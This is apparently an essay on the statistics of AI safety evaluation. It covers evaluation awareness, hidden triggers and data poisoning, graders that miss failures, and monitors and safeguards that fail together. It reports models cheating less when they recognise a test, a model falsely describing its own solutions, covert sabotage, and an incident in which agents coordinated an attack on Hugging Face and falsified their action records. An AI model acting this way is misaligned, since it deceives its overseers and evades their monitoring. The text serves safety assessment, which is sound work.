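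These scores probably overstate how often a model would notice a test unprompted, because the researchers asked directly and chose the questions that worked best for each model. But they had to assume that the models answered honestly. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not look like any one company's traffic.

A model may also recognize a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. So a developer who searches transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will miss some cases. Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from runs without such remarks, but say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

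Awareness of being tested affects the failure rate only if it changes behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat by taking a shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The study was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a developer who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the added line would have underestimated its cheating rate by a factor of almost five.

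Other results show less effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention being tested. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Suspicion of a test could also make behavior better or worse, since a model may behave worse if it thinks that nothing in the simulation is real.

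Anthropic has tried to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An investigator reviews each transcript from an automated audit with interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how strongly the readings connect awareness of the test to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the company's system card that 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the level at which awareness shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changed, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader cannot use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

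Paired tests like peralice's supply a correction only for behavior common enough to appear in the tests. If the agent's true rate of deleting customers' data is one in a million, a thousand runs with the extra line and a thousand without will almost certainly show no deletions. The developer would have to assume that awareness affects rare deletions the same way it affects common cheating. The model may also have recognized some of the runs without the line as tests, so those runs are not a pure sample of its behavior in real use.

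### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is an input that sets off behavior the model otherwise never shows. Someone may plant one by tampering with the training data (security researchers call this a backdoor), or one may arise by accident. Testers are unlikely to find it by chance. If the trigger is one exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 125 trillion candidates. Even if each of the 30,000 test tasks contained 10,000 tokens, the suite could cover at most about one candidate in 400,000.

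Checking the training data may not settle the matter either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data. In one harmless demonstration, the model trained on both gave 72% of its responses in German when the prompt contained a certain name, and none otherwise. A model trained only on the poisoned data never answered in German, so an auditor who tested that data separately would have passed it.

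In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues measured how often a model gave misaligned answers. The rate stayed close to the original model's under an ordinary instruction but more than doubled under the trigger instruction. They worked with small models and poison they had made themselves. They think something similar could happen without an attacker when a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. If one of the specialized models has a bad behavior, the new model might show it only in that model's field.

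This weakens a natural argument the coding agent's developer could make for a low starting belief, which is that they screened every dataset and found nothing. The effect of a mixture is not the sum of the effects of its parts, so clean results on each dataset are not strong evidence about the model trained on all of them. The developer has to examine that model itself, and a test of it that omits the trigger has a likelihood ratio of 1.

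### Failures that the judge misses

A kind of harm that the judge never recognizes has the same effect as a missing test condition, because a safe agent and an agent that does this harm produce the same record. The usual error bars do not account for this. Lynch and colleagues say that their error bars, which show how far a rate might move if they drew another 20 runs, do not cover mistakes by the model that classified the transcripts.

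Adding a human reviewer helps less than one might hope. When peralice's automated graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, a quick look suggested that the graders had bugs, since the model's account of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the account was false, as the numbers it gave for its solutions differed from those in its code. peralice caught this only because the graders had flagged the solutions.

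A developer can measure a judge by planting known failures among the transcripts. If the judge catches 300 out of 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of failures of that kind. A second judge that applies a different standard helps in looking for kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using two judges when preparing training tasks. One checked whether a piece of work met the written criteria, and the other checked whether it achieved the purpose behind the task. Tasks on which the judges disagreed were potentially open to exploitation. The coding agent's developer could do the same with a sample of its 30,000 clean runs, asking the second judge whether a customer would object to anything the agent did.

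### Tests drawn from real use

One remedy is to make the tests more like real use. The developer can take tasks from a customer trial and have the new agent redo them in a sealed copy of the customer's system. This lowers s, and because a real person wrote the task, the agent has less reason to suspect a test. A simpler version for chatbots, which Li and colleagues attribute to researchers at OpenAI, removes the last answer from a real conversation and has the new model write another.

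Such tests still show signs of their origin. Li and colleagues found that a conversation's apparent realism depended partly on which family of models had written the original answers. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the last nine messages. For an agent, the sealed copy must also respond as the customer's system would over dozens of steps. The tasks come from past use, so they cannot include an unreleased library version.

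Release gives the most realistic evidence. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' or developers' work. METR worried that evaluation awareness had weakened the company's alignment tests, which had also missed some minor misbehavior. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record covers conditions that no tester would have invented. But the public suffers the effects of any failure that release reveals, and the record gives no protection against a trigger that has yet to appear.

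### Looking inside the model

Two models can behave identically on every test and still differ inside. A model with a hidden trigger must contain something that responds to the trigger, so an inspection can have a likelihood ratio well away from 1 where tests cannot. Suppose the belief in a library flaw is 5%, as before, and inspectors find 60% of such flaws and raise a false alarm for 2% of sound models. The belief falls to 2.1% if they find nothing and rises to 61% if they raise an alarm. Even this mediocre inspection changes the belief more than 30 billion clean tests do.

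Interpretability researchers are developing tools for this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not ensure that the descriptions are true, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

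Tools that change a model's internal activity can also make a test informative again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they got it to behave during tests as it did with real users. A developer could rerun the coding agent's tests with such an adjustment, but would need a way to check that the adjustment worked, because the developer would not already know how the agent behaves in real use.

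The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has the more ambitious aim of using a model's structure to calculate how often it will do something, without having to observe the behavior. The estimators that Wu and Hilton tried on small models came out of this program. Suppose the coding agent deletes data only when two internal signals are active together, and each is active in one task in a thousand. If nothing links the signals, they will coincide about once in a million tasks, and the developer can work this out without seeing a deletion. But a method has to find any links, both in the model's billions of parameters and in the tasks that customers set. If it misses one, its estimate could be too low by a factor of up to a thousand.

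Unlike most interpretability work, this program does not require the calculation to make sense to a human reader. The calculation does require a stated distribution of inputs. A trigger that almost never appears in ordinary tasks would contribute almost nothing to an average over them, so the developer would have to consider a much wider range of inputs to learn that the trigger exists.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work and toward research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining the mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of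 defense. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The change is partly a response to a greater need for inspection. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may catch less. For now, inspection cannot justify near-certainty that a large model has no hidden flaw. It can provide limited evidence, like that from the inspectors with the 60% catch rate, if someone measures how strong that evidence is.

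### Choosing between more tests, different tests and inspection

Before gathering more evidence about a doubt, the developer should write down the hypotheses it wants to distinguish and what each predicts the evidence will show.

1. If they predict different failure rates on tasks like those already tested, more samples will help, up to about n = 3/s. At that point the bound on the failure rate in use is about 2s, and infinitely many further tests could only halve it.
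2. If they differ only in a situation that someone can describe, the developer should build that situation, and a few tests may be enough.
3. If nobody can describe the situation, or the agent would recognize the test, the developer should inspect the model, using a method whose catch rate and false-alarm rate it has measured on planted flaws.

Under the first rule, with s at 0.001, the coding agent's developer should have stopped after about 3,000 tests, but it ran 30,000. Another 30,000 would lower the bound on harmful acts from about 11,000 a month to 10,500. If the developer instead used the money to find and test half of the situations it had missed, and the agent passed, the bound would fall to about 6,000. Neither set of tests would change the 5% belief in a library flaw unless it happened to include that version. If inspection cannot reduce that belief enough before the release date,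 the developer can still withhold the agent's permission to delete files.

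## Unknowns shared across copies, safeguards and time

If the developer releases the coding agent while still thinking there is a 5% chance it has a flaw, that uncertainty applies to every copy, every month, and perhaps to safeguards built on the same model. How the risk adds up depends on whether the uncertainty is about one fact or many separate events.

Adding up risk across months or copies can easily go wrong, as in an argument about an imaginary AI system called SketchyBot. Running SketchyBot for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world. The chance of surviving 60 months would then seem to be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so five years of use would have about a 95% chance of destroying the world. By the same reasoning, running 60 copies for one month would be equally dangerous.

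The person who made this argument later realized that it fails if the 5% expresses ignorance. There might be a 5% probability that SketchyBot will destroy the world on its first day and a 95% probability that it is completely safe. The risk is then 5% whether it runs for a month or five years, and whether there is one copy or a thousand.

Most real doubts are mixed. For example, an analyst might give a 4% probability to disaster on the first day, and otherwise expect a 1% chance of disaster each month. The risk in the first month is again about 5%, but the risk over five years is 1 − 0.96 × 0.99^60, or about 47%. The table compares four beliefs that imply the same risk in the first month.

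| Belief about the system | Risk over 1 month | Over 12 months | Over 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance of disaster every month | 5% | 46% | 95% |
| 50% sure that the monthly chance is 10%, otherwise zero | 5% | 36% | 50% |
| 4% sure of disaster on the first day, otherwise a 1% chance every month | 5% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% sure of disaster on the first day, otherwise safe | 5% | 5% | 5% |

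Commenters on the SketchyBot argument pointed out that independence makes risks compound, whether or not anything is random. Suppose a system with good aims goes wrong on 1% of the questions a person might ask. If the person has no idea which questions those are, the total risk grows with each new question, even if the system always answers a given question the same way. A random risk doesn't compound if it arises only once. If training has a 5% chance of giving a system bad values, running the system for longer doesn't increase that chance.

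The argument's author counted survival as some evidence of safety, though not strong evidence, because a dangerous system might wait before acting. If a dangerous SketchyBot would strike on its first day, one quiet day shows that it is safe. But if it would wait a year, twelve quiet months leave the 5% chance that it is dangerous unchanged. If it would strike with a probability of 20% each month, one quiet month lowers the 5% only to about 4%. One commenter, an engineer who keeps online services running, described the opposite of a delayed danger, with most of the risk coming when people first switch on new hardware or code. The timing affects which precautions are worth taking, since running a system only for short periods helps against a danger that builds up slowly but not against one that arrives on the first day.

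### The average rate and the chance of any failure

Let p be a system's unknown failure rate, n the number of runs, and E an average over the analyst's beliefs about p. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − E[(1 − p)^n].

A common shortcut puts the average rate into the formula for a known rate:

1 − (1 − E[p])^n.

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) proves that the shortcut never gives the lower of the two figures. For a given average rate, the chance of no failure is lowest, at (1 − E[p])^n, when the analyst knows the rate exactly. It is highest, at 1 − E[p], when the analyst thinks the system either always fails or never does. SketchyBot's 95% and 5% are therefore the two extremes for an average monthly risk of 5%.

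The expected number of failures is n × E[p], however uncertain the analyst is about the failure rate p. When the analyst is very uncertain, most of those expected failures come from the possibility that the system is bad and would fail many times. Failures after the first don't raise the chance of having at least one, so for the same E[p], greater uncertainty makes it more likely that there will be no failures at all.

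The difference can reverse a comparison between systems. Strigini and Wright describe one system with a failure rate of almost exactly 1 in 10,000, which has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Another has an average failure rate of 1 in 100, but nearly all of this comes from a 1% suspicion that it always fails, so its chance of surviving 1,000 demands is close to 99%. The second system is almost ten times less likely to fail during those demands, even though its average failure rate is 100 times higher.

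Strigini and Wright argue that this makes it safe to use the average when estimating whether a system will ever fail. They warn that the average does not, in general, give a similar bound on the probability of a particular number of failures. Suppose the coding agent's average failure rate is one in a million runs, and customers run it 10 million times in a month. If the developer knows the rate, it should expect about ten harmful acts, and almost never more than 25. If the developer instead thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault that causes harm once in 10,000 runs, and is otherwise sure the agent never causes harm, there is a 99% chance of no harmful acts and a 1% chance of about 1,000. Using only the average in the second case greatly overstates the chance of any harm and misses the chance of 1,000 harmful acts.

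Strigini and Wright mainly had in mind products that people withdraw after the first dangerous failure, which prevents later ones. The coding agent's customers start more than 200 runs a minute. If it takes a day to notice a harmful act and stop the agent, every copy will have been exposed to the same fault by then.

### Two monitors with one unknown miss rate

Ignoring an unknown that safeguards share makes a system look safer than it is. Suppose two monitors built on the same model watch the coding agent, and a harmful act succeeds only if both miss it. They have the same miss rate, m. The developer is 90% sure that m is 0.001 but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5, because the model may have a blind spot for this kind of harm. For any given m, each monitor misses acts at random, independently of the other.

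The average miss rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. Multiplying 5.1% by itself suggests that both monitors miss about 0.26% of harmful acts. But m is the same for both, so the developer should square it before averaging:

0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 2.5%.

The correct figure is almost ten times higher. In general,

E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m),

where the variance, Var(m), measures how unsure the developer is about m. Multiplying the averages leaves out exactly this term. A third monitor of the same kind would bring the joint miss rate down only to about 1.25%, although multiplying the averages would suggest 0.013%.

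The error changes direction because SketchyBot does harm if it fails in any month, whereas a harmful act gets past the monitors only if they all fail. A shared unknown makes outcomes more alike, which reduces the chance of at least one failure and increases the chance that they all fail.

*Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981), a paper for engineers who estimate risk, described this mistake. If an analyst judges two valves of the same type from the same data, the valves share one uncertain failure rate. A simulation that draws a separate rate for each valve makes the pair look too reliable. Nuclear analysts call this shared uncertainty a *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, covers how to handle it when calculating a plant's risk.

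Since this dependence comes from ignorance, a small experiment may remove most of it. Suppose testers plant 20 harmful acts and one of the monitors catches them all. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.5 would catch all 20 about once in a million tries. The developer can then nearly rule out the blind spot, and the estimated joint miss rate falls from 2.5% to about one in a million. To get the same result with more monitors of the same kind, the developer would need 17. The test is informative only if the planted acts resemble the real ones, since a blind spot might cover only acts the testers didn't think of.

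A weaker but unrelated monitor can also be better than a second copy of a good one. If the developer replaces the second monitor with one that misses 20% of harmful acts for unrelated reasons, the joint miss rate is 0.051 × 0.2, or about 1%, compared with 2.5% for the matching pair. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail with probability one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but with probability 0.1 if they were perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not measure how strong the correlation is.

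### Dependence that remains when the rates are known

Two safeguards can fail together even if the developer knows both miss rates exactly. In what engineers call a *common-cause failure*, one cause disables several components, as when a fire destroys a pump and its backup. A fault in the logging software could likewise leave both monitors without a transcript to read.

A simple way to allow for this is the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its partner. If each monitor misses one act in 1,000 and 10% of its misses have a common cause, both will miss about one act in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their misses were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of whether different checks on AI agents fail independently, places its question in this engineering tradition.

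Safeguards can also fail together because some cases are hard for both. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of a difficult 1% of harmful acts and none of the rest. Each then misses one act in 1,000 overall. If their misses within the difficult cases are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one act in 10,000. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two fallible channels, as they call the separate parts of a system that can each prevent a failure:

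P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Here pA and pB are the channels' overall failure rates, and θA and θB are their chances of failing on a particular case. The covariance is positive when cases that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. More data on each channel separately would improve the estimates of pA and pB but would not show the covariance.

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defense program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs, written by various agents and models in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. Each program had already passed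 200 screening tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so changing the model or language did not always help.

When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures still fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures in the test. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in a million inputs. A safety case that multiplied the failure rates would therefore have overstated the average group's reliability by a factor of more than a hundred.

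Language models share mistakes in other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one public test, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may therefore overstate how diverse a set of models is.

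The causes are less clear. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defenses against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training. It attributed 71% of the association between the defenses' failures to how hard it was to get each harmful behavior from the undefended model. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that harder questions explained little of this. If the trend continues, a capable model used to monitor another will increasingly share its blind spots.

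### A possibly perfect second channel

Littlewood and Rushby found an arrangement in which two small probabilities can be multiplied. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B reactor, which has two systems that can each shut it down. The primary system uses about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its engineers might be able to argue that its design is perfect, meaning that it would never fail because of a design fault.

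The coding agent's developer could build something similar to prevent the deletion of customers' data. Channel A is a language-model monitor that misses a known share pA of attempted deletions. Channel B is a small program that denies permission to delete, and pB is the probability that it is imperfect. Either can stop an attempt. Littlewood and Rushby's reasoning then has four steps:

1. If the monitor catches an attempt, the data is safe.
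2. If the program is perfect, the data is safe whatever the monitor does.
3. A deletion can therefore succeed only if the monitor misses it and the program is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect program fails every time the monitor does.
4. Whether the program is imperfect is a fact about the whole program, and it is the same for every attempt. Once pA and pB are known, learning this fact gives no information about whether the monitor will miss a particular attempt.

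It follows that

P(an attempted deletion succeeds) ≤ pA × pB.

If the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000 and the program has a 1% chance of being imperfect, at most one attempt in 100,000 should succeed.

The fourth step would fail for two fallible monitors, because a miss by one suggests that the case is difficult, so the other is more likely to miss it too. Replacing the second monitor's miss rate with the probability that a program is imperfect removes this problem, since a perfect program has no difficult cases. The third step deals with an imperfect program by assuming that it fails whenever the monitor does.

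*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the result with two urns. One holds a ball for every demand the system could face, coloured black if the demand defeats channel A. The other holds a ball for every program the same development process could have produced, coloured black if the program is faulty. A draw from one urn has no effect on a draw from the other.

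But the developer draws from the second urn only once. There is a 99% chance that the program is perfect and no deletions succeed, and a 1% chance that it is faulty, in which case about 100 could succeed over 100,000 attempts. Treating the average of one in 100,000 as a separate chance on each attempt would wrongly give a 63% chance of at least one deletion over the same number of attempts. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) similarly warn, in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, that the chance of surviving many demands cannot be calculated directly from the average failure probability.

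### Doubts about both channels at once

So far we have assumed that the developer knows pA and pB. In practice it only has beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be linked even though the events are not. If the monitor unexpectedly misses several planted deletions, the developer may suspect that its engineers misunderstood which data belongs to customers, and that the same misunderstanding could have spoiled the small program. The average of pA × pB would then be higher than the product of the two averages, as it was for the two monitors with a shared miss rate.

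Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a link can come only from doubts about something common to both channels, such as the requirements or a shared mechanism. They set aside a probability C for these doubts and assume that both channels are useless if the doubts are justified. The limit becomes approximately

C + PA × PB,

where PA and PB are the assessor's average values for the two probabilities. In Britain, assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 for any system, however good the evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C.

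*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example with this value and with PA and PB both at one in 1,000, for a total of 1.1 in 100,000. Nearly all of the total comes from C, so making either channel ten times better would reduce it only to 1.01 in 100,000. A developer in this position would do better to have outsiders check the requirements than to keep improving the monitor.

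Littlewood and Povyakalo avoid estimating C. They use only the assessor's beliefs about each channel separately and assume the least favorable link between those beliefs. If an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that pB is below one in 100, they can be at least 90% confident that the system's failure rate is below one in ten million. That rate is the product of the two bounds, and the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of the two 5% doubts.

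The same beliefs give a much worse result for the average failure probability, which could be as high as about 5%. This happens if the two doubts always coincide, leaving a 5% probability that both channels are useless. The least favorable case for the confidence statement is instead that the doubts never coincide. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no higher than one in 1,000 and pB no higher than one in 10, Littlewood and Povyakalo's formula lowers the highest possible average to about 5 in a million. A safety case that reports only the 90% confidence could hide how much the average depends on the other 10%.

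In the worst case, even an endless clean record does not raise an assessor's confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues therefore build on the weaker idea of quasi-fault-freeness described earlier, and call a channel *quasi-perfect* if its failure rate is below some tiny limit ε. If pB is now the probability that channel B is not quasi-perfect, the limit becomes

ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

In one example from Zhao and colleagues, with ε at one in a million, the upper bound on the doubt about quasi-perfection starts at about 10%. It falls to 4.7% after 1,000 clean tests, 2.5% after 100,000 and about one in a million after 10 million. They consider the gains modest for the number of tests that is usually practical, though a small permission program might run 10 million tests in a few hours.

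None of these results helps when both channels are too complex for anyone to claim that either is perfect or nearly so, as with two language-model monitors. The developer then has to test the two together. If testers plant 3,000 varied deletions and none gets past both monitors, the 3/n formula gives an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the joint miss rate, at 95% confidence. The test supports no lower limit, even if multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates gives one in a million.

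### Why copies of one model are not independent trials

All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a fault in one is present in all of them. They also tend to make the same mistakes when they work separately. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of language models agreed on forecasting questions. For separate runs of the same model, the correlation was about 0.68. If n forecasters all have correlation ρ with one another, they are worth about

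n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten copies this comes to 1.4. For a million copies it is still less than 1.5, because adding copies averages out only the part of the error that they do not share.

Copies that communicate can become even more alike. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 began communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, METR relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, so the finer counts are approximate.

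Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 3.5% of the total. If each agent had independently had that probability of attacking, we would expect about 19 attackers among the 533, but there were at least 480. The 533 were not a random sample, because they had all found the message board, and agents that shared this condition were very likely to join.

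Many of the agents had also unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they shared a reason to look for ways to cheat. Many agents ran on the same model, although several models took part. METR found that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned task but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers. The counts cannot show how much each factor contributed.

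To estimate the risk of a joint attack, a developer has to count groups of agents rather than individual agents. Suppose it has run 30 batches of 10,000 communicating agents without a joint attack. Counting agents gives 300,000 clean runs and an apparent upper limit of one in 100,000 per agent. But each batch is a single trial for a joint attack, so 30 clean batches rule out only rates above about 10% per batch. Even that limit assumes the batches are independent, which they may not be if all 30 use the same model and the same tasks. Tests of single agents don't provide direct evidence of how agents behave in a group.

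Monitoring failures can be dependent in the same way. METR found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it noticed were small-scale tests, but the ability to falsify records had spread from agent to agent. A monitor that relies on those records could start missing harmful acts by many agents at about the same time, and its miss rate from earlier, separate runs would be a poor predictor of how many it would then miss.

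The coding agent's developer can reduce the harm from a shared fault by releasing the agent in stages. Suppose 1% of customers use it for the first month, for a total of 100,000 runs. A fault that causes harm once in 10,000 runs should then cause harm about ten times, instead of about 1,000 times if all customers had used the agent. This works only for faults that appear in ordinary use, so it would miss the fault in the earlier example, which appears only with a new library version.

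## Chance and ignorance in tests of dangerous capabilities

The coding agent's tests looked for harm it might do during ordinary work. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers instead tell a model to do something harmful, so it is reassuring when the model fails. If the coding agent could not attack a network even when a skilled person tried to get it to, the developer could use the argument from inability. For that kind of harm, it would then matter much less whether the agent has hidden triggers or its monitors share a blind spot. But a model can fail a test because of obstacles that an attacker could remove.

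### Four doubts about one score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, measures hacking skill partly with *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. There are four reasons to be unsure what this score means about how dangerous the model is.

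Luck is one source of uncertainty. AISI gave the model ten attempts at a 32-step attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, and it completed three. With three successes in ten, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. A later version succeeded six times out of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The later version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had, which is better evidence of progress.

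The score also depends on the choice of tasks. The Decoder reports that AISI's suite has 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. A different selection might have suited the model better or worse. Another factor is *elicitation*, testers' efforts to draw out a model's best performance with good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing power. Finally, someone has to judge how success on such tasks would translate into harm to people.

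Whether the next attempt at a task succeeds is partly chance. The rest is ignorance, including doubt about the success rate itself.

| Doubt | What reduces it | Does the usual error bar cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Luck in the attempts | More attempts at each task | Yes |
| Choice of tasks | More tasks, of more kinds | Only if the calculation treats the tasks as a sample |
| Elicitation | Better prompts and tools, larger budgets | No |
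| Step from score to harm | Evidence about real targets, attackers and defenses | No |

### More runs or more tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs a model K times on each of Q tasks and averages the results. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of the model's success rate between tasks, and σ_w the typical standard deviation of single results within a task. If the tasks are a random sample of the kind that matters and the runs are independent,

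variance of the average score = σ_b²/Q + σ_w²/(QK).

The standard error is the square root of this variance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. With standard deviations of 0.4 between tasks and 0.3 within them, running 50 tasks once each gives a variance of 0.16/50 + 0.09/50 = 0.005.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 0.071 |
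| 50 tasks, 100 runs each | 5,000 | 0.057 |
| 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 0.035 |

Running each task a hundred times removes nearly all the luck but doesn't change the first term of the formula. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error and requires only 4% as many runs.

The two standard deviations are realistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks was about one half, the standard deviations are 0.41 and 0.29.

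This pattern also matters for an attacker who can keep trying. If the model had a 50% chance of success on every task, ten attempts at a task would almost always include a success. With GPT-5's pattern, which gives the same average score, ten attempts would include a success on only about two thirds of the tasks.

An evaluator who cares only about these 50 tasks can drop the first term. The standard error is then 0.042 with one run per task and 0.004 with a hundred. A company that needs a model for exactly those tasks could use this smaller standard error, but a regulator worried about hacking in general could not. An error bar is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether it applies only to the tested tasks or to hacking in general.

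New tasks can be expensive to write. If a task costs 100 times as much to create as to run, the formula gives the smallest standard error for a fixed budget when K is (0.3/0.4) × √100, or between seven and eight runs per task, compared with METR's six. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) stresses that the tasks also need to come from enough different sources. If the 50 tasks come from only five sources, and differences between sources account for a quarter of the between-task variance, the standard error of a single run through the tasks rises from 0.071 to 0.11.

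### From simple error bars to layered models

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) helped bring this kind of statistics into language model testing, with recommendations for running tests and reporting the precision of the results. Error bars in the field typically rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve.

Tests of dangerous capabilities often produce few results. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but show that it usually makes error bars far too short on small, specialized ones. In the extreme case where a model succeeds in all 12 attempts, the usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives zero, as if the model were certain never to fail. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all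 success rates as equally likely instead gives a 95% range from about 75% to nearly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods like this one, as well as non-Bayesian methods that are better than the usual one.

Another problem is that test results come in layers, with attempts grouped within tasks and tasks within areas of skill. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at AISI fit a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which estimates the success rates and how much they vary at every layer together. Suppose an AI model solves one task in its only attempt, while similar tasks have an average success rate of 30%. That result alone would give an estimate of 100%. The hierarchical model gives an estimate between 30% and 100%, closer to 30% if the similar tasks have much the same rates. Each estimate comes with a curve of belief, like the f(p) that Kaplan and Garrick drew over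 a failure rate.

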